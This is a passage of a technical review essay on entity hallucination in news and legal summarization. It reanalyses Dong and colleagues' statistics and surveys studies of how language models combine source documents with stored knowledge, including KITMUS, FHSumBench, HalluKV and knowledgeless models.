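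Dong and colleagues report that the preference for revised entities is significant (p < 0.05, two-sample t-test). A simple recalculation, which is not in the paper, gives a p-value well above 0.05. The percentages correspond to about 77 judgments for the revised entity and 64 for the original. If the two were equally good, the revised entity would be expected to get half of these 141 judgments, or 70.5, with a standard deviation of √141 / 2, or about 5.9. The observed 77 is only 1.1 standard deviations higher, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about three times in ten (p ≈ 0.3). An ordinary two-sample test on the same percentages gives a p of about 0.2.

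Even these figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because the 288 judgments appear to be three people's ratings of the same 96 items. The annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.74), so the second and third ratings of an item add little new information. They were also shown the reference and told to judge factuality against both it and the article, which favours whichever entity the journalist used. The human ratings tend to favour the revised entities, but they can't confirm that revision made the summaries more accurate.

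### Missing sentences, imperfect references and old facts

The journalist did not need to infer Cambridgeshire from Wimblington, because the county was in the article's opening sentence, which XSum removes. *FEQA* (2020), the paper that introduced the faithfulness measure of that name, gives a similar case. The article mentions only "Ms Wood", while the reference identifies her as Leanne Wood, the leader of Plaid Cymru. *FEQA* lists this among the dataset's limitations, whereas Dong and colleagues treat such cases as uses of world knowledge. At the thesis defense, Dong raised as a question the stronger idea that people use one-step reasoning when they summarize.

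Their use of CNN and the Daily Mail is a partial answer, since the references there are highlights published with the article, not sentences cut from it. Dong and colleagues kept only the examples in which the linker found at least one location in the reference that was missing from the article. These made up about a third of the training set (95,387 of 287,226 examples), so additions are not unique to XSum. They are less common elsewhere, though. *How well do you know your summarization datasets?* (2021) reports a manual analysis that found a missing entity or missing evidence in 18% of CNN and Daily Mail samples and about 55% of XSum samples. The linker's higher figure for CNN and the Daily Mail probably includes linking errors and places that a reader could infer. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports unsupported information in 25–40% of the summaries in XL-Sum, a later multilingual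 news dataset.

The way XSum was built weakens the claim that its references show how people reason. It has less bearing on whether the correction is useful, because someone who reads only the summary needs the right county regardless of why it was missing from the article.

Using the reference as the measure of truth is a separate problem. Maynez and colleagues had also assumed that the journalists' additions were true, but Dong and colleagues go further and count an entity as an error if it differs from the reference, even when it is true. They acknowledge this with the Manhattan example and offer the human comparison as a check, but that check is too weak to settle the matter. Dong describes the result more modestly in the defense slides, as more entities "matching human choices".

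Wikidata is incomplete. About 40% of the locations in XSum's references were neither in the article nor one step away, and Dong and colleagues blame this partly on missing entries. They add that the approach may not work for subjects that no knowledge base covers, such as fiction. Choosing a task for which the facts are known to exist is one way to reduce the problem. *Reducing Hallucinations in Entity Abstract Summarization with Facts-Template Decomposition* (2024) does this with SlotSum, which summarizes documents about a single entity. SlotSum writes a template with empty slots, fills them with facts predicted from the documents, and corrects those facts from an outside source. The paper's dataset combines two earlier collections based on Wikipedia and includes trustworthy facts to use in the correction. Hallucinations decreased after the correction in both automatic and human evaluations.

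Wikidata also changes over time. Dong and colleagues note that it listed Joe Biden as president of the United States when they did their work, which was wrong for the older articles in their datasets. They say their gains came mostly from locations, where facts seldom go out of date, and leave the effect of time to future research. FILM is easier to update, because a developer can replace facts in its memory without retraining it. When Verga and colleagues substituted a new answer for every question in a test set, FILM gave the new answer in 54.5% of cases, or 70.3% after they removed all other facts about the entities involved. But a summary of a 2012 article should name the president of 2012, and a plain triple of subject, relation and object doesn't include a date.

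## Document and memory in large language models

Large language models learn from a much wider range of text than BART or T5 did, and the facts they retain in their weights are known as parametric knowledge. If such a model summarizes a news story and writes "Cambridgeshire", the name could come from the article, the weights or a mixture of both, and the sentence looks the same in each case. Cheung and his co-authors have studied how models use the two sources, mostly through tasks simpler than summarization.

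### Combining a text with stored knowledge

In the example of Juncker's title, document and memory complement each other, since the article supplies the surname and the model supplies the office. *The KITMUS Test* (Arodi, Pömsl and colleagues, including Cheung, 2022) tests this kind of combination. Each item is a short text with an ambiguous pronoun. In one, Servin is a judge, Kea is a baker, and "he" is happy to relax after a day of deciding cases in a law court. To work out that "he" is Servin, a reader needs to know that Servin is a judge, which only the text can supply, and that judges decide cases, which a pretrained model has probably already learned.

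The researchers varied where the second fact came from. Some texts left the fact out, some stated it, and others used invented occupations or duties, so that it could be learned only from the text. Six human participants averaged over 90% on every version. When they saw the story without the facts, most said the question had no answer, which suggests that the wording did not reveal it.

The best system was BERT4Coref, a pronoun-resolution program built on the language model BERT. After training on a standard collection of texts, it did worse than guessing. The table shows its accuracy after further training on 2,000 KITMUS examples. Each text mentions four people, so guessing would score 25%.

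| Source of the fact about the occupation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Memory only | 94 |
| Memory and text | 96 |
| Text only: real occupation, false duties in real words | 48 |
| Text only: invented occupation, real duties | 43 |
| Text only: invented occupation, duties in made-up words | 26 |

The test occupations did not occur in the training examples, so BERT4Coref had learned to combine a name from the text with what BERT already stored about an occupation. It did much worse when the text alone explained the occupation, even though a reader can solve those items by matching a repeated phrase. Arodi and colleagues suggest that BERT splits made-up words into pieces that carry no meaning. The score in the third row, where the text contradicts what BERT had learned, is no lower than in the fourth row, where it doesn't, so contradiction probably wasn't the main problem. BERT dates from 2018,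 so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

### Facts a model stores but fails to produce

A model may give a false answer because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but produced something else. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024), Yu, Cao and colleagues, including Cheung and Dong, tried to tell these cases apart. They gave three models about 80,000 prompts to complete, such as "The capital city of France is", without a source document. Llama-2 completed 49.7% correctly, GPT-J 26.6% and Pythia 24.8%.

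Earlier research had found that a model recalls a fact in two steps. Feed-forward blocks in the lower layers gather attributes of the subject, and attention in the upper layers then selects the one that answers the prompt. To find out which step had failed, Yu and colleagues converted the intermediate outputs into scores for every token in the vocabulary. They attributed an error to missing knowledge if the correct answer did not reach the top 1% in any layer's feed-forward output for the subject, and to faulty selection otherwise.

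Faulty selection accounted for 77.9% of Llama-2's errors, 69.8% of Pythia's and 32.7% of GPT-J's. These shares depend on a generous cutoff, since the top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens. A second experiment still supports the division between the two kinds of error. The researchers added noise to the subject until the model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, then swapped individual internal outputs between runs to see which ones mattered. The lower feed-forward blocks mattered most for the first kind of error and the upper attention layers for the second.

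In selection errors, the subject was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one (1.69 against 1.17 on the paper's measure). A model can therefore retrieve the correct fact but still give a wrong answer that is more frequently associated with the subject. A model's uncertainty may not indicate which kind of error it has made. The paper describes the models as less certain when knowledge is missing, but the uncertainty it reports is slightly higher for selection errors (4.76 against 4.54).

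The researchers also trained the models to repair both steps, by adding this term to the usual training loss:

loss = −Σ log p_m(y) − Σ log [p_a(y) / p_a(y′)]

Here y is the correct answer and y′ is the model's wrong one. The probabilities p_m and p_a come from the feed-forward and attention outputs, and each sum runs over a chosen range of layers. The first part strengthens the correct answer where the model gathers attributes, and the second favours it over the wrong answer where the model selects an answer. On questions that people had typed into Google, the repaired Llama-2 correctly answered 47.6% of paraphrases of questions it had previously got wrong, and it kept 95.5% of its earlier correct answers. With ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 41.8% and 82.3%. The training had supplied the correct answer to every question, so these results measure how well a model absorbs corrections,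 not whether it would make fewer errors on questions no one has corrected.

### Context that changes an answer without containing it

A document can also influence an answer that has nothing to do with it. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao, Marc-Antoine Rondeau and Cheung (2025) put an irrelevant sentence in front of each prompt. Given only "The original language of A Hunting Accident was", a model answered "English". After a sentence about the Toyota Alphard it answered "Japanese", and after one about the opera composer Amilcare Ponchielli it answered "Italian". Neither sentence mentions a language. They argue that the model first selects the kind of answer required, here a language, and then combines this with a feature of the context, such as Japan.

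The researchers tested 106 million sentence-prompt pairs covering 39 types of fact. Llama-3's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but 38.3% of its answers changed, so most of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or offset each other. People then examined 500 candidate answers that entered a model's top three only after the researchers added the sentence. Of these, 71.0% were of the right kind and reflected the context.

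The models' internal activity fits this account. General words such as "languages" scored highly before any particular language did, and answers based on the prompt then competed with answers based on the added sentence. The researchers took 1,000 cases where the added sentence had determined Llama-3's answer and blocked attention to that sentence in two layers. In 465 of them, the answer switched to one based on the prompt. The added sentence determined the top answer almost as often in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 (23.8% of cases) as in the 8-billion-parameter version (25.2%).

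In this example, the model got "Japanese" neither from a statement in the context nor from anything it had learned about the film. Cheng and colleagues also found correct answers that arose in the same way, so a true addition to a summary doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. How often this happens in real summaries is unknown, because the study paired sentences and prompts artificially and used base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

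### When the document contradicts memory

In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) from Dong's group at the University of California, Riverside, studied direct conflicts between a document and a model's memory. They used questions about names that several people or works share. For instance, Mistral-7B consistently answered that Wang Nan is a table tennis player. The researchers gave it a short biography of a different Wang Nan, a speed skater, placed within varying amounts of irrelevant text.

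Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both followed the supplied passage less often when it conflicted with what they had learned. They gave the answer they had learned more often as the irrelevant text grew longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between agreeing and conflicting passages reached 10 points.

A table tennis player called Wang Nan does exist, so the remembered answer would pass a careless fact-check. Only the document shows that the answer describes the wrong person, so even an evaluator who cares mainly about truth has to read the source.

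Making a model better at finding information in a long text can weaken its use of memory. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested STRING, a technique that changes how a model represents the distance between words. It improved answers that depended on the text but worsened answers that depended on memory, because the models more often took answers from irrelevant passages.

They also wrote questions that require both the document and the model's memory, such as what the author of a named book likes best. The model has to recall who wrote the book, then find a sentence they planted about that person. With three similar sentences added as distractors, Llama-3.1 scored 67.5% at 8 billion parameters and 71.8% at 70 billion. Qwen2.5 rose from 73.1% at 7 billion to 97.8% at 72 billion, so the benefit of a larger model depended heavily on the model family.

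Summaries of long documents can also become unfaithful when developers compress a language model's key-value cache to save computer memory. This cache holds intermediate results for each token the model has processed. Fu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Cache*, another paper from Dong's group, found that aggressive compression raised hallucination scores in long-document summarization to as much as 3.36 times the baseline. Their remedy, HalluKV, works on the attention heads that retrieve information from the source. It removes some of these heads' stored results for words the model has already generated, which keeps their attention on the source. This lowered hallucination scores by up to 5.48 points on average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

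### Whether language models can judge additions

Developers now often use one language model to judge another's output. *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such judges can tell true additions from false ones. (This is Rui Cao of Cambridge, not Cheung's student Meng Cao.) Its benchmark, FHSumBench, contains 1,336 summaries, split into groups of similar size with a true addition, a false addition or no addition.

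To build it, they took summaries that people had marked as correct, some from the 2022 entity annotations, and added a Wikidata description to a name. "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom" is a true addition to a story that gives only the city's name. For false additions, they used a description of something else, as in "Belfast, a city in America".

The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three groups. In the two-stage method, the judge first checks each claim against passages from the article, then requests any outside information it still needs.

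| Judge | Without retrieval | Two-stage retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.328 | 0.464 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.460 | 0.466 |
| GPT-4o | 0.461 | 0.501 |

The 2022 classifier EntFA scored 0.321, compared with 0.319 for random guessing. EntFA was designed to check names that BART had added, and it probably missed many of these descriptions because they contain no name.

Additions that were true but absent from the article were the main difficulty. Qi and colleagues examined 30 errors that GPT-4o made when they told it to reason step by step. In 19 of them, it classified the summary as containing no addition, either because it relied on its own knowledge rather than the article or because it treated the added description as part of the article.

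Two-stage retrieval corrected 11 of those 19 errors, but the outside information was not very independent. A Wikipedia lookup had found relevant material for only 55.2% of the entities, so the researchers had GPT-4o write the background instead. When they used Wikidata, Llama3-8B's score fell from 0.464 to 0.313, slightly below guessing, even though the true descriptions had come from Wikidata. They attribute the drop to failures to match names to entries.

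Larger Qwen2.5 models were better judges up to 32 billion parameters, but the 72-billion version scored no higher. All of these models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The additions are also artificial because each is a description attached to a name, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they were not trying to imitate the errors models make.

Like the earlier annotation studies, the benchmark treats news articles as correct, so it has no category for a summary that is faithful to its article but false.

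### Adding outside facts or suppressing them

If evaluators can't reliably sort the additions, developers can still influence how many a model makes. Two recent papers take nearly opposite approaches.

Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2025), in *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away*, trained models to add outside entities to legal summaries, as experts do. In EUR-Lex-Sum, a collection of European Union laws with expert summaries, 66% of the entities in the summaries do not appear in the document, and in a private French collection the figure is 68%. For example, the experts' summary of one 2019 regulation lists two 2020 regulations that amended the rules. Unlike XSum's first sentences, these references were never cut from the source, so they are better evidence that people add outside facts deliberately.

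Their method links documents, topics and entities in a graph and looks for entities in related documents. It places 20 of these entities before the document, in both training and use. On EUR-Lex-Sum, the summarizer reproduced 30% of the experts' outside entities, up from 19%, counting only those that occur somewhere in the collection. On the French documents, the share rose only from 9% to 10%.

Bendahman and colleagues also report that "non-factual" entities on EUR-Lex-Sum fell from 73% to 68% of those generated. Their formula counts every entity missing from the expert's summary, even if it is true or appears in the source document, so the real rate of false entities must be lower. Some errors were still serious. One summary cited Regulation 2017/1939 instead of 2017/1938, which would lead a lawyer to a different law. No experts have yet evaluated the summaries.

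Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to prevent models from storing such facts. They replaced named entities in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184, using the same placeholder each time a name recurred within a document. When the model answers a question, a program replaces the names in the question and the evidence, then restores them in the answer. The table compares two models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. The first two rows give accuracy on LAMA, a test of factual recall, and the others give scores on question-answering and fact-checking tests with passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

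| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no evidence | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| LAMA, evidence supplied | 36.6 | 42.4 |
| Natural Questions, retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, retrieved passages | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER, retrieved passages | 79.6 | 84.2 |

The knowledgeless model had lost nearly all its factual recall but made better use of evidence. It also declined to answer more often, on 19% of Natural Questions items compared with 11%. Cohen and colleagues describe relative gains of 20–25% with retrieved passages, which fits the two question-answering tests but not FEVER, where the gain was about 6%. The study did not cover summarization or models with more than 3 billion parameters.

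The two approaches are more compatible than they seem, because both supply outside facts in the input, where a person can inspect them. A knowledgeless summarizer could not recall Juncker's first name or office, but it could copy them from a reference entry placed beside the article. The program that inserts the placeholders would first have to assign "Mr Juncker" and "Jean-Claude Juncker" the same placeholder, whereas at present it generally gives different forms of a name different ones.
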